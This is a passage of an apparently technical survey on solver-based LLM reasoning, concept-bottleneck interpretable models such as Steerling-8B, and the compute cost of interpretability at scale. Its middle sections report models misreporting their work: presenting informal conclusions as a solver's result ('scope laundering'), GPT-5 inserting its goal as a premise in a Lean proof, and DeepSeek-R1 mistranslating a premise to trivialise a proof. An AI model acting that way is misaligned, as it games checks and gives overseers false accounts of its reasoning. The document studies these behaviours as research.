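| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
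| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 | 100 |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| Canoğlu and Qara's step-by-step method | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 100 |

Translation still helps most on ProofWriter's short, regular sentences. On FOLIO, LINC and the single translation did slightly worse than chain of thought.

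When Logic-LM fails to translate a question, it falls back on chain of thought, and its scores include these answers even though they come with no proof. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logic-LM with GPT-4 scored 43.0% with the fallback and 19.6% without it on AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the American law school admission test. The share of answers produced by the solver therefore matters to anyone buying such a system for its transparency.

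### How well models translate single sentences

Older estimates of translation quality disagree widely. For GPT-4 without worked examples, the FOLIO study put it at about 52%, while another dataset, MALLS, seemed to put it around 80%. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that both tests were flawed. FOLIO's test checks whether the translated story leads to the right conclusion, so one bad sentence counts the same as many. MALLS compares formulas with a similarity score that can give full marks to "some country" in place of "every country". Its guidelines for annotators also accepted "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim".

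Brunello and colleagues separated choosing the vocabulary from writing the formula, two tasks that earlier tests had combined. They gave the models a vocabulary, such as "cat(x) means x is a cat", and used a solver to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference. OpenAI's o3-mini was right on 94% of 159 sentences from a university logic course and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. GPT-4o-mini scored 84% and 73%.

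The FOLIO figures are probably too low. Brunello and colleagues inspected 302 sentences for which every attempt by both OpenAI models was marked wrong, and found that the reference answer was wrong in 93 of them. They also ruled out simple memorisation as the main explanation by asking the models to pick the right formula from nine that differed in small ways, such as a switched quantifier. o3-mini chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

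So these models were much better at translation than the older benchmarks suggested, at least when someone else had chosen the vocabulary. That condition matters a lot, because choosing the vocabulary is where "Nazi German politician" went wrong. Small error rates also accumulate across sentences. If a model translates each sentence correctly 94% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all of a six-sentence problem right only 69% of the time.

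### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Legal text is harder to translate because contracts leave much unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used strict logic to relabel several hundred pairs, each made up of a clause from a real non-disclosure agreement and a statement that the clause might support or contradict. A statement counts as entailed only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false, and as neutral if the conclusion needs an extra assumption.

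This moved 71 pairs from "entailed" to "neutral". One clause, for example, lets the recipient use information only for the purpose it was disclosed for. The paired statement says the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. A lawyer might accept the inference, but it assumes the agreement states the purpose. Even trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The researchers then compared three ways of answering on a set enlarged to 610 pairs. The model could answer directly, write formulas and report their result itself, or write formulas for the Z3 solver to evaluate. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows how often the solver code was still unusable after three rounds of repair.

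| Model | Direct answer | Model's own result from the formulas | Z3's result | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model scored higher when it reported a result itself than when Z3 evaluated its formulas. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, higher than Z3's score with the formulas from DeepSeek or Llama.

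Wang and colleagues attribute the models' advantage to unstated assumptions. When a formalisation lacks a necessary link, the solver returns "neutral", while a language model fills the gap and often reaches the expected label. This explanation seems incomplete. For DeepSeek, unusable code alone more than accounts for the 19-point gap. The explanation fits Claude better, because Claude's code always ran in the end and it still did 8.5 points better without the solver. However, Claude also called neutral pairs "entailed" more often than Z3 did (8.9% of pairs against 3.9%), so its assumptions caused errors too.

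The finding the researchers call scope laundering matters more for transparency. They had asked the models to get their results by running the solver, but a model often reported that a statement was entailed or contradicted when running the code gave "neutral". It had reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's. The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid code is excluded. A reader should therefore trust a claim that a solver confirmed something only if the surrounding software recorded the run.

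For "neutral" answers, Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question. A lawyer could then decide whether to accept them. For the clause above, the lawyer would only have to confirm that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure.

### Whether models cheat the proof checker

A model that writes both the formalisation and the proof could make a hard problem easy by changing its premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. They used 303 problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, with Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

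When the models did everything in one pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. When they were free to choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct. When asked to prove something that did not follow, they usually reported failure. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share of wrong proofs with unfaithful premises from 16% to 35%, but these figures rest on only 12 and 17 cases.

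A language model judged which translations were faithful, and its verdicts need some caution. It classed the translations behind 95 of 124 wrong proofs as faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so in those cases either the dataset's label or the judge was probably mistaken. The judge also missed a clear error when DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

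The results changed when the researchers split the task in two. The model first wrote the premises and the goal, and then had to prove the goal without changing either. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added new premises during the proof. In 59 of the 105 cases examined further, the new premise was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start in a way that made the proof easy.

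One problem shows both behaviours. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics, but a fact linking the two is missing. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, got stuck and added the conclusion as a premise, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial. It had written in its reasoning that this reading would have that effect.

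Comparing the premises before and after the proof catches what GPT-5 did, and software can reject such proofs automatically. The comparison misses DeepSeek-R1's error because its premises were wrong from the start.

### Discarding translations that make no sense

Running the solver exposes some bad translations. Each AR-LSAT puzzle has one correct option, so a formalisation that allows no option, or several, must be wrong. Ni and colleagues use this fact in Draft-and-Prune. The language model writes a plan in English, turns it into a program and repairs the program up to twice if it fails to run. The system does this 20 times, discards every program that does not allow exactly one option, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

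With GPT-4, discarding these programs raised accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45.1% to 78.4%. At least one program remained for 91.7% of the puzzles, and the vote was right on 85.5% of those. About one in seven of these answers was wrong even though its program ran and picked a single option. The check would also not help with the loan question, because "unknown" can be a correct answer there.

Newer models benefit less from Draft-and-Prune. With ten programs per puzzle, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 83.0% to 93.8%, but Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.4% with it and 95.7% with ordinary chain of thought. For a model that strong, the reason to use a solver on these puzzles is that someone can inspect the program.

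Canoğlu and Qara check a model's reasoning one step at a time. Their method asks the model for a verdict and a list of steps, each citing the premises or earlier steps it relies on. It translates each step separately and sends it to Prover9, so one bad translation no longer prevents the rest of the problem from being checked. On the three datasets where "uncertain" was a possible answer, 93% of the steps passed. The method keeps a verdict of "true" or "false", but if the verdict is "uncertain", it uses Prover9 to try to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed.

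This second attempt corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. It gave 52 wrong answers in total, including some that had been wrong already, and 41 of the 52 came from contradictory formalisations. A prover can prove anything from a contradiction, so a pipeline should first check that the premises are consistent, as Wang and colleagues' pipeline does.

The method trades some transparency for accuracy. It keeps the model's "true" and "false" verdicts even when some of their steps failed, so many answers lack a complete proof. The share of steps that passed still gives some indication of how reliable a verdict is. On FOLIO, the model's own verdict was right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did.

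### Comparing a translation with the grammar

The reversed loan rule would pass most of these checks, because it runs and contains no contradiction. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) catches this kind of error by deriving the sentence's meaning a second time, without a language model. Its program uses a large hand-written grammar of English to produce every reading it can find. In one reading of "Every student read a book", the students may have read different books, while in another they all read the same one. Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings.

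For "Every audited loan is documented", the reversed formula would fail the test because Z3 could produce a world with an audited but undocumented loan. FOL-Proof rejects a formula only after searching all the readings it can handle. If it cannot finish the search or does not support the sentence's grammar, it abstains.

Clark and Katz tested it on translations by three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Its verdicts matched the reference on 99.7% to 100% of translations across four datasets. Language models used as judges did much worse and tended to accept almost everything. On the researchers' own set of long sentences, the best of these judges accepted 98.8% of correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of those with a deliberate error.

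Many questions go unanswered when the solver may answer only if FOL-Proof has certified every sentence in the problem. All the answers given under this rule were correct, but on ProofWriter it covered just 25.5% of the questions. Using the first translation that ran, without any check, gave correct answers to 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions, but about 15% of the answers given were wrong. Certification covered 70.2% of the questions on RuleTaker, a similar dataset, and 56.7% on PrOntoQA.

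Rejected formulas are also hard to repair. Asking the language model to try again fixed 4.8% of 500 formulas, and describing the problem raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model a formula that the grammar allowed raised it to 62.6%, but the grammar had already done most of the repair in those cases.

These results come from simple, regular English, and each dataset needed its own conversion rules, which the researchers tested partly on benchmark examples. FOL-Proof does not recognise synonyms in general. It also checks one sentence at a time, so it would approve every formula in the *Walden* problem even though nothing states that Harry is a person. It is unclear how well it would handle a contract.

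### Automated Reasoning checks at Amazon

Amazon has sold a version of this design, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. The feature checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, such as a parental leave policy.

According to Amazon's technical documentation, the customer uploads the policy, and a language model drafts a list of variables, each with a plain-English description, and a set of logical rules that use them. The customer is responsible for reviewing and correcting this draft and for testing it with sample questions. When the chatbot answers someone, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks the result against the rules. The service reports whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or is compatible with them but depends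 on further conditions. It can also report that the translation was ambiguous if several attempts disagree.

Writing the rules in advance has an advantage over translating a whole problem each time, because a person can check the rules once and use them for thousands of answers. It also fixes the vocabulary, and Brunello and colleagues found that translation works well when the vocabulary is fixed. But each question and answer still needs a new translation that nobody reviews, and the solver cannot check anything the variables do not express.

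A result of "valid" therefore means only that the translated answer follows from the stored rules. The rules may still misstate the policy, the policy may be wrong, or the chatbot may not have used the rules to reach its answer. If a bank's reviewer had missed the reversed loan rule, the service would confirm that loan 8 was audited because it is documented, citing that rule.

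## Training named concepts into the model

Some hybrids put the symbols inside the network, as a layer of scores for concepts that people can name, instead of having a solver work on formulas that a language model has written. Koh and colleagues introduced the original concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. One part of the network scores a fixed list of concepts, and another predicts the label from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, might have to identify a species from its scores for wing colour and beak shape.

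A fixed list of concepts cannot cover everything a language model needs in order to write, so later versions add others that the model forms by itself. Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, used this design for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights it released in February 2026. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's full account of the model, earlier models of this kind were much smaller and used far fewer concepts.

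### How a logit splits

Like any language model, Steerling-8B has a final vector $h$ at each position. Before computing the logits, it rewrites this vector as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the vector the model has learned for that concept. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for the unlabelled concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that the concepts fail to reproduce. Multiplying $h$ by $W_y$, the stored vector of output token $y$, gives the token's logit, which therefore splits in the same way:

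$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y) + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Suppose the prompt is "Before renting a flat, read the" and the token is " lease". With invented numbers, the logit might break down like this:

| Part of the vector | Score | Effect at full score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Household budgets | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
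| Cookery | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| All unlabelled concepts | – | – | 2.5 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.5 |
| Logit of " lease" | – | – | 7.0 |

Setting the tenancy score to 0 lowers the logit to exactly 3.4, as long as the remainder keeps its original value. If the software recalculated the remainder, the new value would restore what the edit removed.

The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as the difference between $h$ and the concepts. Anyone could split an ordinary model's final vector just as exactly into arbitrary directions plus a remainder, so the benefit of the design must come from training, which pushes the named concepts to match their labels and the remainder to matter little.

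### The concept library and the training run

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so it built one with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, and about 80 are labels for tone. A smaller model then used the concepts to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

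Those labels are rough. The Mistral model that had written the tags and named the concepts also judged how clearly each assigned concept appeared in passages the labelling model had not trained on. Its average score was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present. Although the judge was not independent, people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave slightly higher scores than it did.

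A label also covers a whole passage, typically 150 to 256 tokens, without showing which words express the concept. During training, the model combines its token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. Training raises this value for concepts on the passage's list and lowers it for the others. It also trains the 101,196 unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and randomly drops the remainder so that the model does not depend on it. The whole concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters, and would make up less than 1% in a frontier-scale model with a library of the same size.

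Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that works in blocks of 64 tokens and was trained to fill in masked ones. A user can therefore mask "renting" and measure the change in the logit of " lease". This avoids a major weakness of deletion tests on ordinary models, which give the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Masking a word may still have little effect if other words give the same clue.

The masking also hurt the model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Guide Labs gradually increased the share of hidden tokens during pre-training, and the scores fell in the second half of the run. Training on another 150 billion tokens, with less masking and a better mix of data, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

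### What the concept layer costs

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that does not grow with the model. To test this more thoroughly, Guide Labs trained many small models with and without the concept layer, including both diffusion models and ordinary ones that predict the next token. As compute increased, loss fell at least as fast in the models with the layer as in those without it. The team thinks this result makes the design look slightly better than it is, because the large concept library holds back the smallest models. It concludes that the layer adds a small fixed penalty.

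*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes these experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists for the models with concepts differ by a factor of only about 30. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, fairly close to the actual 2.72. However, Guide Labs reports no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so the claim of a fixed penalty at this size rests on extrapolation.

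Instead, the company compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are the average benchmark scores in per cent:

| Model | Base version, 7 tests | Instruction-tuned version, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
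| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 10% below the average of its peers, and Guide Labs emphasises this gap. The gap is about 26% for the instruction-tuned version, which most users would want. The models differ in data and training as well as compute, so neither figure isolates the effect of the concept layer. All the peers are far behind current flagship models.

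The same small models provided evidence on whether interpretability improves with scale. With more compute, they detected the labelled concepts better, kept named and unlabelled concepts more separate, relied less on the remainder, and learned concept vectors that better matched their names. Guide Labs made two forecasts of Steerling-8B's results, one from compute alone and one from model size and the amount of data. The model's concept vectors matched their names slightly less well than either forecast predicted. It relied on the remainder more than the compute forecast predicted but less than the size-and-data forecast, and it separated the two groups of concepts better than the compute forecast predicted but worse than the size-and-data forecast. The trend looks real, but Guide Labs' conclusion that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows is too broad, because all four measures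 concern only the concept layer.

### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs measures the share of a prediction that passes through the concept layer as

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unlabelled}| + |\text{remainder}|},$$

where each term is that group's total contribution to the logit. In the " lease" example, the share is 6.5 / 7.0, or 93%, but the named concepts alone account for only 57%.

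For Steerling-8B, the average was 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives over 84%. All three figures count both groups of concepts, so readers can't tell from them how much of a prediction depends on concepts that people named in advance.

The only separate estimate comes from *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an engineer's trial of the base model. On the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", named concepts accounted for 7% to 18% of each prediction, depending on the token, and unlabelled concepts for most of the rest. The estimate covers only this sentence, and Morishige does not show the calculation. If the result is typical, most of each prediction passes through concepts that had no name during training.

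People can try to name the unlabelled concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this by looking at the tokens each concept promotes. Some concepts are easy to recognise, such as British spelling, typing errors and words for "you" in six languages. On the company's measure of coherence, the unlabelled concepts mostly scored around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the concepts trained with names.

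The release announcement reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without any remainder, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The model may need the remainder while it learns, then come to rely on it less.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

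Because a language model named the concepts, Guide Labs checked whether people found the names sensible. For each of 100 concepts, the team listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well several names fitted the words for each of 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the annotators did not rate every name highly.

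The study supports the names in the library but does not test whether Steerling-8B uses each concept as its name suggests. To test this, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens its vector promotes. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning, so a typical concept vector mostly matches its name but also promotes some unrelated tokens.

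### Turning a concept up or down

Morishige raised the score of a concept called "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" while the model completed a sentence about the most important thing to consider when renting. The completion then discussed late rent and eviction instead of location. Raising the score too far made the model repeat itself.

Guide Labs' tests on 72 concepts show a concept layer does not guarantee this kind of control. The team added a concept's vector in earlier layers so the change would pass through the rest of the network. Late in pre-training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the team tried. Training had not included such changes, so the team added short phases in which the model learned to respond to them.

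The later 150-billion-token run included the extra training. After that run, steering's concept score rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and its text quality from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier version to write about the concept had scored lower on the concept (0.91) but much higher on text quality (1.59). On the two scores combined, prompting the earlier version did about as well as steering the later one.

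### Concept leakage

A concept's score may carry information that is not part of the concept's named meaning. Suppose a lending model has a concept called "stable employment", with an effect of 10 on the logit for approval. If the score is 0.75 for applicants from one district and 0.70 for applicants with equally stable jobs from another, the score also encodes the district. The explanation would correctly list contributions of 7.5 and 7.0, but readers could not tell from it that the difference came from the district.

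This is called concept leakage, and training encourages it because the model gets a lower loss when its concept scores carry extra information that helps it predict the next token. One defence is to replace the predicted scores with the correct labels during training, since the model can't add information to the labels. Guide Labs did this about half the time for much of pre-training. In a smaller test, phasing the replacement out entirely reduced the match between concept vectors and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6.

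A deployed model has to use its own scores, so the team phased out the replacement in the later training run. The match did not fall this time, but it measures only which tokens a vector promotes and would not detect information hidden in the scores. A more direct test would train one classifier to predict the applicant's district from the concept scores and another to predict it from the correct labels. If the first classifier were more accurate, the scores would contain information about the district that the labels do not.

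A brief forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises a related worry that training a model to look interpretable could produce concepts that have no causal effect on its decisions. This seems wrong for the last step, because each concept's contribution is part of the logit. The stronger version of the objection is that a concept has an effect but its name describes it badly.

### What remains hidden below the concept layer

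The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might show a large contribution from a Texas concept, but it would not show whether the model had worked out the state first or memorised the answer.

Topic concepts may not explain why the model chose one token over another. If the Texas concept added 5.0 to the logit of " Austin" and 4.8 to that of " Houston", it would look decisive in the breakdown for " Austin" but add only 0.2 to its lead over " Houston". Comparing the concept's contributions to both tokens would reveal this.

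Ismail and colleagues explain why a concept became active by applying Integrated Gradients with the concept's score as the target. This links input tokens to concepts and concepts to the output, but only the link from concepts to the output is exact. Guide Labs accepts this limit and does not claim that every neuron or attention head is understandable.

### The case against explaining a finished model

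Guide Labs argues that people who apply interpretability methods after training are looking for structure that training never required the model to have. A classifier can find information in an activation even if the model never uses that information. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, but people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting values can find different features, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that random autoencoders match trained ones on some tests.

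The company's deeper objection is that equally accurate models can work in different ways, so even a correct explanation describes only one of the models training could have produced. Fixing the list of concepts in advance at least means that explanations of every version use the same concepts.

Defenders of post-hoc methods can fairly reply that a bank needs an explanation of the model it deploys, whatever another training run might have produced. Two models that share a vocabulary of concepts may also compute their concept scores differently. And some post-hoc explanations have passed demanding tests. For example, when Anthropic replaced a model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

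The claim that ordinary models lack readable structure has also weakened. Guide Labs looked at randomly chosen neuron directions in three open models and found no clear pattern in the tokens they promoted. But Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B found an understandable role for most neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Steerling-8B also depends on post-hoc methods. It uses Integrated Gradients to score input tokens, and people have to name its unlabelled concepts after training.

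Training named concepts into a model gives a more reliable explanation of its last step than most post-hoc methods can. Explaining the earlier steps still requires the same tools as for any other model.

### From a narrow bottleneck to several checkpoints

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) uses much smaller sets of concepts for particular tasks. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT define concepts for classifying reviews and news, with categories such as sport and business. A short list is easier to check by hand, but it would leave most of a general assistant's work unexplained.

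In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) objects that a single concept layer captures only one moment in a multi-step computation, so a reviewer cannot tell which step went wrong. Yang proposes models with several internal checkpoints, each holding a readable value that later steps must use. For a refund request, for example, one checkpoint would hold the refund amount, which the company could correct before the model acted.

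An exact amount can hold less hidden information than a score with many decimal places, so such checkpoints might reduce leakage. But the network that produced the amount would still be opaque, and might have produced it for a bad reason.

Yang reports no experiments with such a model. The closest example is NLProlog, a system that builds its answers from symbolic proof steps and uses a neural network to judge how similar the symbols are. Yang sees three obstacles to a general version:

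- No existing set of symbols covers everything a general language model can discuss. The Cyc project began trying to write one by hand in the 1980s.
- Most systems that combine networks and symbols follow a fixed workflow for a single task.
- Nobody has a general way to decide which knowledge needs exact rules and which depends on degrees of similarity.

### What a developer would have to change

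To use Guide Labs' full design, a developer with a trained flagship model would have to label the training text with concepts and retrain the model from scratch. Guide Labs says its approach can also work during fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees. The fine-tuned model would need its own evaluation, and its explanations would not automatically apply to the original.

The flagship could remain an ordinary next-token model, because the concept layer works with either type. But the flagship would not have learned to handle missing tokens, so it would need further training for masking tests and possibly for concept steering.

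Deployment would also require new software. Morishige could not run Steerling-8B with two widely used serving programs, vLLM and llama.cpp, and had to use Guide Labs' own software. The base model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, June 2026) offered the instruction-tuned version by invitation as a research preview.

The narrower design takes less work, because a developer could leave the flagship model alone and train a separate bottleneck classifier for one task, such as sorting complaints. Yang's proposal would take the most work, since the developer would first have to invent a general set of symbols and a way for the network to use them. Before committing a flagship model to Guide Labs' approach, a developer could train two mid-sized models on the same data, one with the concept layer and one without. This would directly measure how much capability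 is lost by adding the layer and show what share of the predictions passes through named concepts.

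## Applying the techniques at production scale

Many of the experiments described so far used short prompts and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Commercial products run much larger models on prompts of thousands of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B is convenient for estimating the computing resources the techniques need at that size, because its weights are public and its design is conventional. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each.

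### The bill for one large model

A full set of attention maps for a prompt of 8,192 tokens contains 126 × 128 × 8,192² entries, or about 1.08 trillion. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.2 terabytes, compared with 0.8 terabytes for the model's weights. The total grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt of 128,000 tokens would need more than 500 terabytes. But someone who has already chosen an output token to explain needs only one row from each map, and these rows take up 264 megabytes in total.

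The other techniques mainly require computing time. The estimates below assume a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 500 tokens and an H100 graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A forward pass needs about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass to the input embeddings needs about the same number. The model would fill at least eleven 80-gigabyte processors, so the times are totals across several machines.

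| Task | Passes through the model | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps for each answer token | 25,000 forward and backward | 35 hours |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps for the whole answer | 50 forward and backward | 5 minutes |
| Patching each layer at each prompt position | 126,000 forward | 71 hours |
| Patching each head at each prompt position | 16.1 million forward | 9,100 hours |
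| Attribution patching of the same heads | 2 forward, 1 backward | 6 seconds |

Scoring the whole answer at once saves a great deal of time, but it gives each prompt token a single score, so it can't show that one clause of the prompt affected only the last sentence.

Patching software can skip the layers below a patch and the positions before it, which cuts the computation to about a quarter. But these figures are for one pair of prompts, and a convincing result needs many pairs. Naseem (2026) calls patching the gold standard for causal attribution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, but lists the amount of computation it needs as a limitation.

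Most of the computation for attribution graphs goes into training the transcoders, before any graph is made. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that reads text and images. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100s. A graph for a simple question about an image then took 20 minutes on one H100. To label the graph's roughly 1,000 features, the team also needed examples that activate them. Finding these took 20 GPU-hours, 60 times the GPU time needed to compute the graph.

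If training compute grew in proportion to model size, training transcoders for Llama 3.1 405B would take nearly 50,000 GPU-hours. Barez and colleagues call training cross-layer transcoders for frontier models intractable. That judgement may be too pessimistic for developers with a lot of computing power, since Anthropic used attribution graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic mentions the graphs in the model's system card (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests.

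A solver pipeline adds ordinary calls to the language model. LINC needs ten calls for each problem, and Draft-and-Prune's 20 attempts need between 40 and 80 if each plan, program and repair takes one call. The customer pays for every call and may have to wait longer for an answer. A concept layer such as Steerling-8B's calculates its scores during the normal run, so most of the extra work is in training.

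### What serving software and newer designs change

Model-serving software usually uses fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, which never store the attention matrix, so there are no saved weights to plot. The kernel processes the keys and values in blocks. For each query, it keeps the largest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running weighted total of the values. It rescales the sum and the weighted total whenever a larger score appears, and at the end it divides the weighted total by the sum. The output matches ordinary attention apart from rounding.

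A researcher can switch to a slower version that stores the matrix, or recalculate only the rows of interest. Kernels built for training keep one number per query, $L_i = \log \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$, and any single weight follows from it:

$$\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}.$$

For Llama 3.1 405B, the keys for 8,192 tokens take up 2.1 gigabytes, so recalculating a row of attention weights is easy. Integrated Gradients and patches to a head's output work with a fused kernel, but editing individual attention weights does not.

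Llama 3 also has only eight sets of keys and values per layer, so 16 heads share each set. Patching a key or value therefore changes all 16. To test a single head, a researcher has to patch its query or output.

Sliding-window attention limits each head to recent tokens, such as the last 1,024. For 8,192 tokens, the attention map becomes a narrow band that needs about an eighth of the memory of a full map. But if every layer has this window, information from 5,000 tokens back takes at least five layers to reach the current position, and no single map shows the connection. Many models mix these layers with full-attention ones, so readers need to know which kind of layer a map came from.

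Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with one matrix that the model updates at every token. In the simplest version,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

The last expression still gives a number for each earlier token, so a researcher can draw a map. These numbers can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not shares of attention. Patching also becomes less precise, because $S_t$ combines information from the whole text so far and replacing it changes all of that information at once.

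Mixture-of-experts models need less computing time. Llama 4 Maverick has 128 experts but uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). For this model, the 35-hour estimate for Integrated Gradients would fall to about an hour and a half, although all the experts would still have to fit in memory. The routing that undermines completeness in Integrated Gradients also complicates patching, because a patch can change which experts later layers use. Repeating the patch with the original experts fixed shows how much of the effect came from the change of experts. Rarely used experts are harder to study because an ordinary sample of text contains few examples of their use.

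Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. Using 4-bit weights would shrink Llama 3.1 405B from 810 to about 200 gigabytes, but rounding the weights also changes the function the model computes. Integrated Gradients can still work on the rounded weights. If the software also rounds activations, the output changes in small steps and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so researchers have to substitute an approximate one. Rounding can also distort comparisons between models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) used 8-bit weights for LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B because of memory limits but kept the smaller models at their native precision, so any difference between the large and small models could partly reflect the rounding. Researchers who explain a more precise version than the one users get should at least check that both versions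 give the same answer and rank the same tokens highest.

### Choosing a token in a long output

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may also make dozens of tool calls. Someone has to decide which of these tokens to explain.

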